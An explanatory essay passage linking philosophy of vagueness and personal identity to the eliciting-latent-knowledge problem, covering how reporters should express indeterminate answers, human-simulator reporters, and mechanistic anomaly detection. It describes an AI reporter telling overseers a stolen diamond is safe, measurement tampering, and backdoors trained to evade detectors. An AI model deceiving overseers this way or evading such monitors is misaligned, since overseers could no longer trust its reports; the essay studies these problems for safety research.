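Animalists think a person is a human animal. On their view, Alice died when the machine destroyed the animal she was, whether the machine then built one copy, two or none. People who care instead about whether enough of the brain survives can accept My Division and still refuse to enter Alice's machine, because only the surgeons preserve the brain.

David Lewis thought that two people were there all along, as Williams (2014) explains in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*. For Lewis, a person is made up of short-lived stages, such as Alice at noon on Tuesday. A person is a largest possible collection of stages in which every stage has a close psychological connection to every other. After the copying, the stages of the first copy aren't directly connected to those of the second, but both are connected to the stages before the scan.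 So there are two such collections, Alice-1 and Alice-2, which share everything up to the scan. Both go into the machine and both come out, so the answer to "Did Alice survive?" is yes, whichever of them "Alice" refers to. Williams adds that it is indeterminate *which* of them she is, since before the scan her word "I" could equally well refer to either.

The drawback of this view is that it implies two people were sitting in Alice's chair at breakfast, and that there were two only because of what the machine did later that day.

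In an early paper, Parfit considered the suggestion that the two resulting people are one person. He also conceded that someone who disagrees with him about a particular operation needn't be making a mistake. His argument requires only *some* case in which that person, too, finds it hard to believe there must be an answer. This makes it harder to dismiss than a claim about one machine, but an AI asked about a particular machine still has to answer about that one.

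Suppose that before Alice goes in, the predictor assigns a 50% chance that the machine fails to start and she walks out unharmed, a 20% chance that it kills her and builds nothing, and a 30% chance that it makes the two copies. A three-part answer gives the probabilities of a clear yes, a clear no and an indeterminate outcome, in that order. If Parfit is right, the answer is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). With the same physical predictions, an animalist reporter counts the copying as death and outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), while a reporter that follows Lewis counts it as survival and outputs (0.8, 0.2, 0).

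A reporter could also be unsure which view is right. If it gives 40% to Parfit's view, 40% to animalism and 20% to Lewis's, it should divide the 0.3 in those proportions, which gives (0.56, 0.32, 0.12). The last number drops to 0.12, but the chance of copying is still 30%, so an overseer who cares about copying would want that figure as well.

### How much to believe an indeterminate claim

The rest of this example assumes that Parfit is right about the copying. Someone who accepts this must still decide how confident to be that Alice survived. Williams points out that theories of indeterminacy often leave this open, so someone who accepts one doesn't know what to believe about borderline cases. He asks how confident God, who knows every fact, would be in an indeterminate claim. Even among supervaluationists, he finds room for four answers: no confidence, full confidence, confidence that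 matches the share of precisifications on which the claim is true, and no settled level.

The philosopher Hartry Field defends a version of the first answer in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. He starts with an ordinary probability function *P* and an operator *D*, which means "it is a determinate fact that". He then defines a person's degree of belief in a statement *A* as

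*Q*(*A*) = *P*(*DA*).

On this account, believing something means believing that it is determinately so. For Alice, *Q*(she survived) = 0.5 and *Q*(she didn't survive) = 0.2. These add up to 0.7, and the missing 0.3 is the probability that the question is indeterminate. "Either she survived or she didn't" still gets the value 1, because it is a logical truth and so determinately true. Field proposes that regarding a question as indeterminate is the same thing as having degrees of belief in its two answers that sum to less than 1. For questions that certainly have an answer, *Q* obeys the usual laws of probability.

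Field's function allows for higher-order vagueness, in which the borderline region has no sharp edge. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.3 comes from outcomes in which it is unclear whether her survival is indeterminate (say the second copy lives for only a moment). Then the degree of belief in "it is indeterminate whether she survived" is 0.2, and the three degrees of belief sum to 0.9. To make a three-part answer sum to 1, the reporter has to draw a sharp line between determinate and indeterminate outcomes, which Field's function doesn't require.

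A sum below 1 can also come from ignorance. Suppose every outcome of the machine is clearly either survival or death, but the predictor knows only that the chance of survival is between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest probability it can give to survival is 0.5, and the lowest it can give to death is 0.2, the same two numbers as before. Field discusses this rival explanation and replies that such lower bounds obey different laws across many connected statements, and that they lose information about the probabilities behind them. He seems right about both, but an overseer who sees only the two numbers for Alice can't tell which explanation applies. So the reporter should label the missing 0.3 as indeterminacy or ignorance.

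Williams raises a problem for extending this account to the future. Some philosophers think it is now indeterminate whether a spinning coin will land heads. If indeterminacy calls for no confidence in either answer, these philosophers would have to reject both "it will land heads" and "it will land tails", but nobody rejects both while a coin is spinning.

Stephen Schiffer (2003) claims in *The things we mean* that there are two kinds of partial belief: standard partial belief, which ought to obey the laws of probability, and vagueness-related partial belief, which needn't. They differ over conjunctions, for example. If Alice's and Bob's survival each depends on a separate coin toss, the probability that both survive is a quarter. If it is instead indeterminate whether each of them survived, someone who half believes each claim may also half believe that both survived. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-Related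 Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, accepts Schiffer's starting observation that people's opinions weaken as they approach the borderline cases and then give way to the opposite opinion. But Wright notes that partial belief is so common that it doesn't at first look like a promising way to explain what a borderline case is. Schiffer therefore needs the second kind to be distinct from the first.

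According to MacFarlane, Schiffer also denies that indeterminacy is a third status alongside truth and falsity, and he explains what it is for a claim to be indeterminate in terms of someone *taking* it to be indeterminate. If the relevant attitudes are human ones, a reporter would have to predict our attitudes to know whether a question is indeterminate, which is uncomfortably close to what a human simulator does. Field objects that the two kinds of belief follow separate laws and neither is a special case of the other. This is awkward in Alice's case, because the predictor is unsure whether the machine will copy her and the result is indeterminate if it does, so the reporter needs some way to combine the two.

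Nicholas Smith combines them by taking averages. On his view, a degree of belief is an expected truth value: multiply the probability of each outcome by how true the claim would be in that outcome, and add up the results. If "Alice survived" is half true when the machine copies her, this gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

*Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe 2017) objects that degree theories of vagueness don't help to explain degrees of belief. Still, Smith's formula correctly allows different indeterminate claims to deserve different confidence. Williams shows what goes wrong if they all get about a half. For any one atom in the borderline part of the diamond's replacement, it is indeterminate whether swapping that atom ended the original diamond. The owner would then have to be about half confident that it did, and just as confident about the next atom. On a theory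 of degrees, the claim about any single atom is almost completely false, so it gets almost no confidence.

Epistemicists need no new theory of belief. They think there is a fact about whether the copied Alice survived, and the predictor gives her survival an ordinary probability *c*, so the total is 0.5 + 0.3*c*. If *c* is a half, the total is 0.65, the same as Smith's number, although Smith thinks the claim is half true and the epistemicist thinks it is either wholly true or wholly false. Field objects that epistemicism blurs the distinction between questions that nobody can answer and questions that have no answer. He points out that the physicists Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. The example shows that the distinction can matter in science, but an epistemicist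 could accept that and still think that vague questions have answers.

### One forecast, four numbers

An overseer who insists on a single probability forces the reporter to do something with the 0.3. There are at least four options:

- **Count the copying as a no.** Only the clear yes contributes, so the answer is 0.5. This is Field's degree of belief, and also the result for a standard supervaluationist, for whom a borderline claim isn't true.
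- **Count it as a yes.** The answer is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Williams associates this with subvaluationists, who think a claim is true if it is true on at least one precisification.
- **Count it as half.** The answer is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, as in Smith's calculation.
- **Leave it out.** The clear outcomes have a total probability of 0.7, and survival makes up 0.5 of that, so the answer is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. A bookmaker who returned all the stakes whenever the question turned out to have no answer would use this number.

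By coincidence, 0.71 is also the expected truth value if the claim would be 0.7 true of the copies, since 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71. Even an overseer who noticed that the number was unusual couldn't tell from it which method had been used.

The next table applies the same four options to two other forecasts. In the second column, the machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether Alice walks out or dies. In the third, it is certain to copy her.

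| Treatment of an indeterminate outcome | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Count it as a yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Count it as half | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave it out | 0.71 | 0.5 | no answer |

Counting indeterminacy as half gives the coin toss and the certain copying the same probability, though it seems like a fair compromise. The top row has a similar problem, since its first two columns are both 0.5.

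Asking the opposite question too helps a little. On the first forecast, the probabilities that Alice *didn't* survive are 0.2, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.29. The probabilities for the two questions sum to 0.7 when the copying counts as a no to both, and to 1.3 when it counts as a yes to both. The overseer could tell from either sum that something was indeterminate, and how likely it was. The other two methods always give a sum of 1 when they give an answer at all, so asking both questions doesn't help with them.

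### Would further facts move the number?

A more general test is whether the reported probability would change if the predictor learned more. In the coin-toss machine, seeing the coin would change it from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. In the copying machine, the predictor already knows where everything goes, and the probability stays at 0.5.

The test also works on the mixed forecast, provided that indeterminacy counts as half. Once all the facts are in, the reporter's 0.65 will become 1 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.2, and 0.5 with probability 0.3. These probabilities make up the three-part answer, so an overseer could recover it by asking where the number might end up and how likely each value is.

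If indeterminate outcomes count as a no, though, the test can't distinguish the copying machine from certain death, because both get a probability of 0 that no further fact will move. The overseer also has to ask whether further facts would move the number to 0 or 1, not just whether they would move it. Suppose a faulty machine makes one imperfect copy, and the predictor learns that the copy has kept 40% of Alice's memories and character, not the 70% it had expected. On a theory of degrees, the number should fall, even though the question may have been indeterminate at both 70% and 40%.

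Field's example of a black hole shows a deeper problem, which is that the test fails if "further facts" means facts that somebody could find out. Suppose the universe is indeterministic and the question is about an event far inside a particular black hole. Tidal forces would destroy any observer long before they could see the event, and nobody could predict it from outside. The probability might stay at 0.5 for ever, yet the question seems as factual as any other in physics.

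One could instead ask what an all-knowing being would say. That gives the right result for the black hole, but for Alice the result depends on whether "Alice survived" is among the facts such a being knows. Epistemicists think it is, but Parfit disagrees, so the result depends on the view we started with. Checking whether more evidence changes the probability is still useful in practice, because most of an overseer's questions aren't about the inside of a black hole. If the probability doesn't change, the overseer at least learns that more sensors won't help.

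### Acting on the answer

People who must act can't always wait for philosophers to agree. Williams borrows a case from Peter van Inwagen in which Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet and someone called Omega walks out. The dials are set so that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha $10,000 afterwards in exchange for $100 now, but to pay the $100 she would have to give up a party. She is entirely selfish. On Williams's figures, her life up to the Cabinet is worth −100, the years after it +100, the riches +100 and the party +10, which gives these totals:

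| | Omega is Alpha | Omega isn't Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the broker | +100 | −100 |
| Go to the party | +10 | −90 |

If *c* is Alpha's confidence that Omega is her, the expected value of paying is 200*c* − 100 and that of going to the party is 100*c* − 90. She should pay if *c* is greater than 0.1. Someone who gives indeterminate claims zero confidence will go to the party, and someone who gives them a confidence of 0.5 will pay.

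Parfit avoids the question of identity by advising Alpha to care about Omega in proportion to the psychological connection between them. If the connection is 0.7, then paying is worth −100 + 0.7 × 200 = 40 and the party is worth −90 + 0.7 × 100 = −20, so she should pay. Williams notes that an Alpha who cares only about herself gets the same values if her confidence that she is Omega is also 0.7. In his general version, her life before the Cabinet is worth *s*, the life after it is worth *g*, and her confidence that she is Omega is *c*. Parfit's method gives *s* + 0.7*g* and hers gives *s* + *cg*, and these agree for every *g* only if *c* = 0.7. This is an argument for matching confidence to degrees of truth, at least for people who accept Parfit's advice and think identity is what matters. Williams is agnostic about the starting point.

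The same reasoning gives a different result when there are two copies. Suppose a broker offers Alice a benefit that only Alice-1 will receive, if she again gives up a party worth 10. Her claim to be Alice-1 is just as good as her claim to be Alice-2, so a theory of degrees gives each claim a half, and she should accept only if the benefit is worth more than 20. But each copy has a full psychological connection to her, so Parfit would tell her to accept anything above 10. If the benefit is worth 15, the two methods conflict. Williams concludes that to match Parfit's advice, Alice must fully believe she is Alice-1 and also fully believe she is Alice-2, without believing she is both. He accepts that different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different levels of confidence. If he is right, a reporter can't safely apply one conversion rule to every indeterminate question.

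With the three-part answer, Alice can do the conversion herself. Suppose she is deciding whether to enter the machine, and she values walking out unharmed at 100, being killed at 0 and staying at home at 60. If she values being copied at *m*, entering is worth 50 + 0.3*m*, so she should go in if *m* is more than about 33. She would probably go in if she thought of copying as travel, but stay at home if she thought of the copies as strangers. Reporting 0.65 in effect sets *m* to 50 for her. She might even like being two people and set *m* to 120, which makes entering worth 86, more than any survival probability from 0.5 to 0.8 would give.

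The difference also matters when deciding whether to gather more information. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith, argues that two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can make different decisions, so we shouldn't merge the two kinds of belief into one number. Suppose, for example, that Alice's executor values keeping her flat at 100 if she survived and −100 if she didn't, and values selling it at 0. At 50%, keeping and selling have the same expected value. If the machine tossed a coin, he should be willing to pay up to 50 to find out how it landed, because he could then keep the flat in the good case and sell it in the bad one. If the machine copied her, an investigator could tell him nothing new, so he would do better to spend the money on legal advice.

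## A swapped chair and a manufactured strawberry: why borderline cases do not excuse wrong answers

The way Christiano and colleagues decide whether a training method has failed leaves little room for using vagueness to excuse wrong answers. If a reporter outputs "safe" for a stolen diamond, its developer could try this excuse by pointing out that philosophers disagree about what "the same diamond" means, or about whether Alice survived the copying machine, and suggest that the reporter merely answered a different interpretation of the question.

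### What counts as a failure

They treat research on ELK as a game between two players. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training could produce a bad one. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible. If the story holds up, the proposal is out, however rarely the situation would arise. To win, the breaker has to show three things:

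1. The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question is about something concrete, and that the situation is a central example of theft or tampering.
3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event and also denies that the event happened.

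A quick swap passes all three tests. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a robber will leave a convincing fake, and therefore forecasts steady footage of a diamond, but the reporter outputs "the diamond is still in the room". A model that can predict what people write about diamonds and rooms has what it needs to understand the question. The answer is plainly false, and the forecast of steady footage depends on the fake. The slow atom swap fails the second test because the same answer would not be plainly false.

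An appendix adds further signs of knowledge, though the authors say they have no formal definition of it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation tracks whether the diamond is there and improves the model's predictions. Another is that the right and wrong answers are far apart, which for a quantity means that the error is large compared with any vagueness in how people define that quantity. For example, nobody has settled exactly where a mountain stops, so a reporter that is 2% out on its volume hasn't clearly failed, but an answer of ten times the volume is clearly wrong even though the boundary is vague.

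These rules test only narrow elicitation. The question must already mean something to the person asking, and its answer must be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. The AI doesn't have to settle definitions or teach people new concepts. Important things may still happen that people have no way to ask about.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. An AI that keeps people safe and gives them time to become wiser doesn't have to know what a good future looks like, because people can work that out later. In the meantime, they mostly need to know whether they really are safe or only look safe.

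### The chair at 7:06

In one of several borderline cases in the appendix on narrow elicitation, an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, while its overseer thinks in terms of solid objects that persist. At 7:06 the overseer asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nothing unusual has happened, the AI should say yes, even though nothing in its model corresponds to a persisting chair. The overseer uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05, and that explanation is correct.

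Now suppose someone took the chair away at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place. The chair looks the same because someone chose a replacement that matched. It would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because it has been standing there undisturbed.

Or suppose that someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. Whether it is the same chair may now be unclear, so a reporter might be excused for either answer. But it has no excuse for saying that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, which is just as false as it was when someone carried off the whole chair.

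The same substitution works for the diamond's owner. Halfway through the slow swap, "Is it my diamond?" may have no answer, but the answer is no if the owner asks, "Does it look the same because it has been lying there undisturbed?"

Christiano and colleagues care about this second kind of question because of what it means for people. If people look safe on camera, we hope that they are living normal lives and that working cameras are recording them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be automata or actors, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. In each case, somebody has had to do extra work to make things look normal. A moving picture could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their business only because someone made sure it would.

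### Bob's neurons, bad air and a strawberry

In another case, tiny machines fill Bob's brain. A friend asks him to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because a machine altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. It is unclear whether Bob himself picked the number. If the overseer asks why he said 7, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as an answer. People don't expect any other explanation for a random choice, and they know as little about the detailed chemistry of neurons as about the machines.

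Then the friend asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time people do have an explanation, that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it. If somebody has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer, "he learned it in school" is unambiguously wrong. So whether the reporter must account for a machine in a given conversation depends on whether the overseer had an explanation that the machine makes false.

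The case of miasma is harder because the human concept is partly mistaken. The overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model attributes it to viruses. Suppose ten guests caught flu at a party, and the overseers ask whether there was miasma there. If miasma is their only explanation for such clusters, Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to say yes, because something real produces these clusters and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If a terrorist poisoned everybody on the guest list, the answer should be no, since the usual cause was absent.

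They admit that the boundaries are fuzzier here, and they would never accept a case about miasma as a counterexample. "Yes" is also a less comfortable answer than it was for the chair, because overseers who hear it might open the windows, which helps against flu, or burn incense, which doesn't.

The last case starts with a request to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. People never decided which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the reporter needn't be right about whether the result is one. The overseer can instead ask how it got there. If the AI assembled it by means that nobody understands, the reporter may answer "something happened that you have no concepts for" but not "someone picked it from a strawberry plant."

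A cleverer AI might have made a plant first, with the right DNA, and picked the strawberry from that. It may be unclear whether this counts as a strawberry plant, so the overseer asks where the plant came from. Ordinary strawberry plants grow from the seeds of earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues expect these questions to lead back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual and that is clearly a strawberry plant. If the AI built something along the way, the overseer should discover that instead.

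### Whether the trail always reaches clear ground

In many of the strange cases, a narrow reporter can warn that something abnormal has happened without answering the disputed question. The copied Alice remembers her breakfast because a machine scanned one brain and built another, which is not how people normally come to remember breakfast. The reporter can point this out without deciding whether Alice survived, but her executor still won't know what to do with the flat.

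A plant's origin is less clear if the AI plants a real seed from a real strawberry plant and, as the seedling grows, replaces some of its cells with manufactured ones. If it replaces one cell in a million, the plant grew from the seed, but if it replaces all of them in an afternoon, it seems wrong to say so. Somewhere in between, "Did this plant grow from a strawberry seed?" is itself a borderline question. Asking about still earlier plants doesn't help, because everything before the seed was normal.

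Smaller questions help. Nearly every cell either clearly came from the division of another strawberry cell or clearly didn't, so the reporter can say that a machine made about half of them. Dorr recommends a similar description for the glass that is two-thirds full. But someone has to think of asking the smaller question, or the reporter has to volunteer the answer, which narrow elicitation doesn't require it to do.

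"Nothing has happened to it" is vague too. Any chair loses a few molecules in a minute and picks up others from the clothes of whoever sits on it. If someone deliberately swaps a single molecule, has something happened to the chair? One could run the sorites argument again, starting from that swap.

Still, substituting one question for the other helps, because they are unclear at different points. Whether it is the same chair is least clear when about half of it is gone. Whether it has been standing there undisturbed is unclear only near the start, when hardly anything has changed and a mistake matters little, and the answer is obvious by the halfway point.

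Whether a history is normal also depends on what usually happens. If people had travelled by copying machine for a century, copying would be the normal reason for a traveller to appear on Mars, and a reporter that checked only for abnormal histories would not flag it. We could not tell whether that was a failure without first deciding whether copying kills people, which is the question we were trying to avoid.

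### Why the excuse fails

The argument against the developer's excuse doesn't need any of these cases:

1. A robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake. Anyone who knew this would say that the diamond is gone.
2. The predictor represents the swap and uses it to forecast the footage.
3. A human simulator outputs "the diamond is safe", because the footage looks normal.
4. Nothing in the first three steps is a borderline case. If we removed every borderline question from the test, the human simulator would still fail.

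So vagueness can't explain why a human simulator gives wrong answers. Borderline labels in the training data might influence which reporter training produces, but they don't make its answer about the fake any less wrong. The human simulator also does badly in borderline cases. If the piecemeal replacement of the chair doesn't show on the footage, it outputs that nothing has happened to the chair.

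The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a reporter could get every central case right and still mislead people about the slow ones. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but they think a method with no unambiguous failures might be good enough to deploy and would be a big improvement in any case.

### Who decides what is unambiguous

One objection is that all this depends on the word "unambiguously", which nobody has defined. Christiano and colleagues agree that for now "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They reply that the missing definition matters very little yet, because every proposal they know of fails in cases where people can easily recognise the failure. By the time researchers have to argue about whether an AI really knew something, they will have made significant progress.

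That is a good reason to start work without a definition. It is less reassuring for someone who must decide whether to deploy a reporter and has found only arguable failures. The phrase "anyone who understood what was going on" is also less definite than it sounds, since people who learn the same facts in a different order can reach different verdicts. One could say that an answer isn't unambiguously wrong if some fair presentation of the facts would lead a sensible person to agree with it. This standard is clearer but more lenient, since a skilled advocate can find a sympathetic way to present many answers.

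Another objection is that narrow answers can all be correct while something terrible happens. Christiano and colleagues themselves give an example in which you watch a ten-second advert that a brilliant marketer chose because he wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them. No single step looks wrong to you. If you ask why you changed your mind, the reporter may attribute it to chance, by the same rule that let it attribute Bob's 7 to chance. You can use narrow elicitation to find out whether the people on camera are alive, but not whether an influence you don't understand was random or deliberate.

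They propose to deal with this without requiring the reporter to recognise manipulation. Before you saw the advert, you might have seen many others instead, and you had no strong preference among them. In nearly all of those possible futures, you think a world full of paperclips would be bad. An AI that gives weight to all these future selves, and not just to the one who saw the advert the marketer chose, won't conclude that you want paperclips.

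This proposal is clever, but it works only if manipulation is rare among the futures that look equally good to you. Christiano and colleagues expect it to be rare, because manipulating you requires choosing actions very carefully. But a planner that searches for outcomes its overseers can't assess might choose its actions that carefully. The proposal also requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this will still be an open problem once narrow ELK is solved.

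### From a standard to a detector

The idea of looking normal for the normal reason began as a way to judge counterexamples. A year later, Christiano tried to turn it into a method in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal mechanism, even if the input and output look ordinary.

For the vault, the method starts with many situations in which nobody tampered with anything and the model predicted footage of a diamond. Researchers use the model's weights and the inputs to look for an explanation of why it makes that prediction so often. When the model predicts the same footage in a new situation, they check whether the old explanation also explains this prediction.

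ARC applies this to a robber who replaces the diamond between two frames of video with a replica that matches it atom for atom. Normally a diamond looks the same from frame to frame because its atoms hold each other in place firmly enough to withstand small disturbances. The robber's swap is an enormous disturbance, engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged. That explanation doesn't apply to it, so the method should raise an alarm without having to decide whether a perfect replica is the same diamond.

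Real models probably have many reasons for a prediction, and some that apply in the training data may be bad. Suppose reasons 1 to *N* account for the footage with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and the bad ones have a total probability of at most ε. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if its probabilities sum to at least (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ). The method raises an alarm if it can find a plausibly good set that doesn't explain the new case.

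For example, suppose the diamond looks safe in training because nobody tried to steal it (probability 0.9), because the lock held (0.099), because an unusual defence worked (0.0005), or because someone tampered with the camera (0.0005). Let ε be 0.001. Without tampering, the probabilities of the other reasons add up to 0.9995, which is above the required 0.999, so a new case of tampering sets off the alarm. Without the lock, they add up to only 0.901, so every plausibly good set includes the lock, and a diamond protected by the lock sets off no alarm. But the unusual defence is as rare as tampering, so it sets off the alarm too.

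ARC regards this as a severe problem, because people want AI to do things in new ways. Its tentative solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, which is also why they agreed in training. A robber has to fake both readings, so the sensors then agree for a different reason. ARC mostly put this idea on hold until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

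On the Alignment Forum, a commenter called Vaniver pointed out that a new cancer drug can't cure anyone "for the normal reason", since nothing has cured that cancer before. Christiano (2022) replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason, but needn't *be healthy* for the normal reason. The same distinction would help with the strawberry if we want to know whether something is really on the plate and don't mind that its origin is new.

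Ramana Kumar suggested that the model might have its own notion of a persisting object, which matches ours in training but differs from it later. Vikrant Varma added that a robber could exploit the difference. This is close to the main worry about indeterminate questions, since the model's notion of "the same diamond" might still apply after a theft, without any change of mechanism. Christiano answered that the method needs only one explanation that fits the training cases and fails on the new one, and he asked what would be happening in the vault. He couldn't construct an example and suspected that there wasn't one. The slow swap doesn't seem to be one either, because predicting it correctly requires representing the thief's equipment putting in new atoms, and nothing like that happens to an undisturbed stone.

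Kumar also objected that the approach is unfalsifiable, because it more or less defines "the model knows the diamond is gone" as "the usual explanation doesn't apply". Christiano disagreed, arguing that one could test the approach by looking for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms although no explanation separates them.

Christiano gave an example from number theory. If *n* is prime, then *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every whole number *x*. A few composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, also pass this test for every *x*. A number can therefore pass for two quite different reasons. There might have been no fast way to distinguish them, but a small change to the test does so. He knew of no clear pair of mechanisms that an efficient algorithm couldn't tell apart, and asked readers to find one.

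### What the tests have found

Researchers have tested simpler detectors on anomalies they planted themselves. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, which a "protector" and a "robber" can then act on. Three measurements check for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one program the robber removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the word. The task is to tell such cases from real successes without correct labels for the hard programs. Across this and three other datasets, the team's methods beat simple baselines most of the time but fell short of the best possible performance.

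The benchmark avoids borderline cases by defining the diamond as safe if the list contains any diamond object at the end. A robber who took the original and left another real diamond would therefore count as having stolen nothing. That definition is reasonable for a benchmark, but the owner might still consider the original stolen.

In 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained "quirky" language models that answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it contains the name Bob. It reported strong results at telling the two modes apart, but a detector could succeed just by checking whether the name was Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, therefore used sixteen names for each mode and tested the detectors on names and harder questions that were absent from the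 trusted data. This generally made detection more difficult.

Their score is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob-like case as more suspicious than a random Alice-like one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think the methods may suit low-stakes uses but not yet high-stakes ones.

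Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and the Mistral detector still scored 0.93 on those questions. This is encouraging because it suggests that a detector can find something about how a model reached an answer even when the answer is right. But the detector might be responding only to the kind of character in the prompt.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead changed a model's weights slightly many times and recorded how much each change affected its answers on trusted examples and on the new one. If the new answer relies on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, the effects should rise and fall together. They tested this mostly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. On image models, their method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven attacks, compared with 0.83 for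 the next best method. On language models, it consistently scored at least 0.98 on the measure that Johnston's group used, even for some models that attackers had trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that inspect internal activity.

Keenan and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that the method detects images unlike those the model was trained on, which they consider an advantage. In the vault it might be a drawback, since a harmless but unfamiliar way of stopping a robber could also set off the alarm.

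## Training losses and truth probes: what they do with statements that are neither true nor false

Borderline questions can make training more likely to produce a human simulator, though they don't excuse its wrong answers. Suppose people train a reporter on questions with yes/no labels. When a labeller has to pick yes or no for a question that has no answer, the label depends on the labeller's habits, not on the vault. A human simulator predicts those habits, so it will match these labels more often than an honest reporter will.

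### What forced labels reward

Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 questions, of which 10,000 are borderline, and both the human simulator and the honest reporter get all the clear questions right. The simulator matches 90% of the borderline labels, making 1,000 errors, because it has learned, say, that labellers count any stone on the pedestal as the original diamond. The honest reporter must also output yes or no, but nothing in the predictor favours either answer, so it matches only half of the labels and makes 5,000 errors. The 4,000 extra errors are only 0.4% of the training set, but the two reporters do equally well on the clear questions, so training that minimises errors will favour the simulator. An honest reporter that output "indeterminate" would do even worse, with 10,000 errors.

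The honest reporter could catch up with the simulator by learning the labellers' conventions and applying them only where the facts don't settle the question. It would then match 90% of the borderline labels and still report a fake as a fake. But it would have to learn both to translate the predictor's knowledge and to predict labellers, while the simulator only has to predict labellers.

Christiano and colleagues argue more generally that any arbitrariness in people's answers gives the human simulator a lower loss than the honest reporter. They don't think this is the main obstacle, partly because ordinary training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels. They also expect that a method that favoured the honest reporter on perfect data would still work with a few bad labels, though how many depends on how fast the reporter learns. If it needed only 10,000 examples, it could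 tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Borderline questions in the made-up training set are a hundred times more common than that.

### Labels that people disagree about

The simulator gains only if borderline labels are arbitrary but predictable. If labellers tossed a coin for each one, nobody could predict the labels, and both reporters would make about 5,000 errors.

There is decent evidence that people disagree about labels because of the items themselves rather than carelessness. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with the human coders in 14 studies. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people, and they disagreed with each other much more on those texts. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the texts or in the coding instructions.

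*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) examines 442 cases in which a model contradicted the label in a dataset of arguments. An annotator judged 205 of them to be borderline and relabelled all 442. The new label differed from the old one in 43.9% of the borderline cases and 2.5% of the others. This difference may be inflated, because the same annotator sorted and relabelled the cases, and someone who wants to change a label may be more inclined to call the case borderline. Of the 90 labels changed in borderline cases, 83 now agreed with the model, which is less impressive given that the model had disagreed with the original label in every case.

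If a second look changes 44% of borderline labels, one person's labels must be hard to predict, which limits the simulator's advantage over the honest reporter. Taking a majority vote among several labellers, the usual remedy for careless labels, makes the labels predictable again. Suppose that on each borderline question 60% of labellers lean one way, and the simulator can predict which way. It matches a single labeller 60% of the time, but it matches the majority of 25 independent labellers about 85% of the time. The honest reporter matches half the labels in both cases, so over 10,000 borderline questions its disadvantage grows from 1,000 errors to about 3,500.

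Majority votes can also contradict each other. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) treats overall truth as a function of what is true according to several competing perspectives. Where the perspectives differ, supervaluationism counts a statement as neither true nor false, but a majority vote still gives it a label. Suppose Alice and Bob each go through a faulty copying machine. Of three labellers, one thinks both survived, one thinks only Alice did, and one thinks only Bob did. The majority labels are "yes" for "Alice survived", "yes" for "Bob survived" and "no" for "both survived". A simulator that predicts each vote separately can match all three labels, which no consistent reporter can do.

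Discarding every question that divides the labellers would remove the borderline cases that people recognise as borderline, but not those that look normal on camera. If a thief is quietly replacing a diamond's atoms, for example, the labellers will all say the diamond is still there.

### A loss for clearly worse answers only

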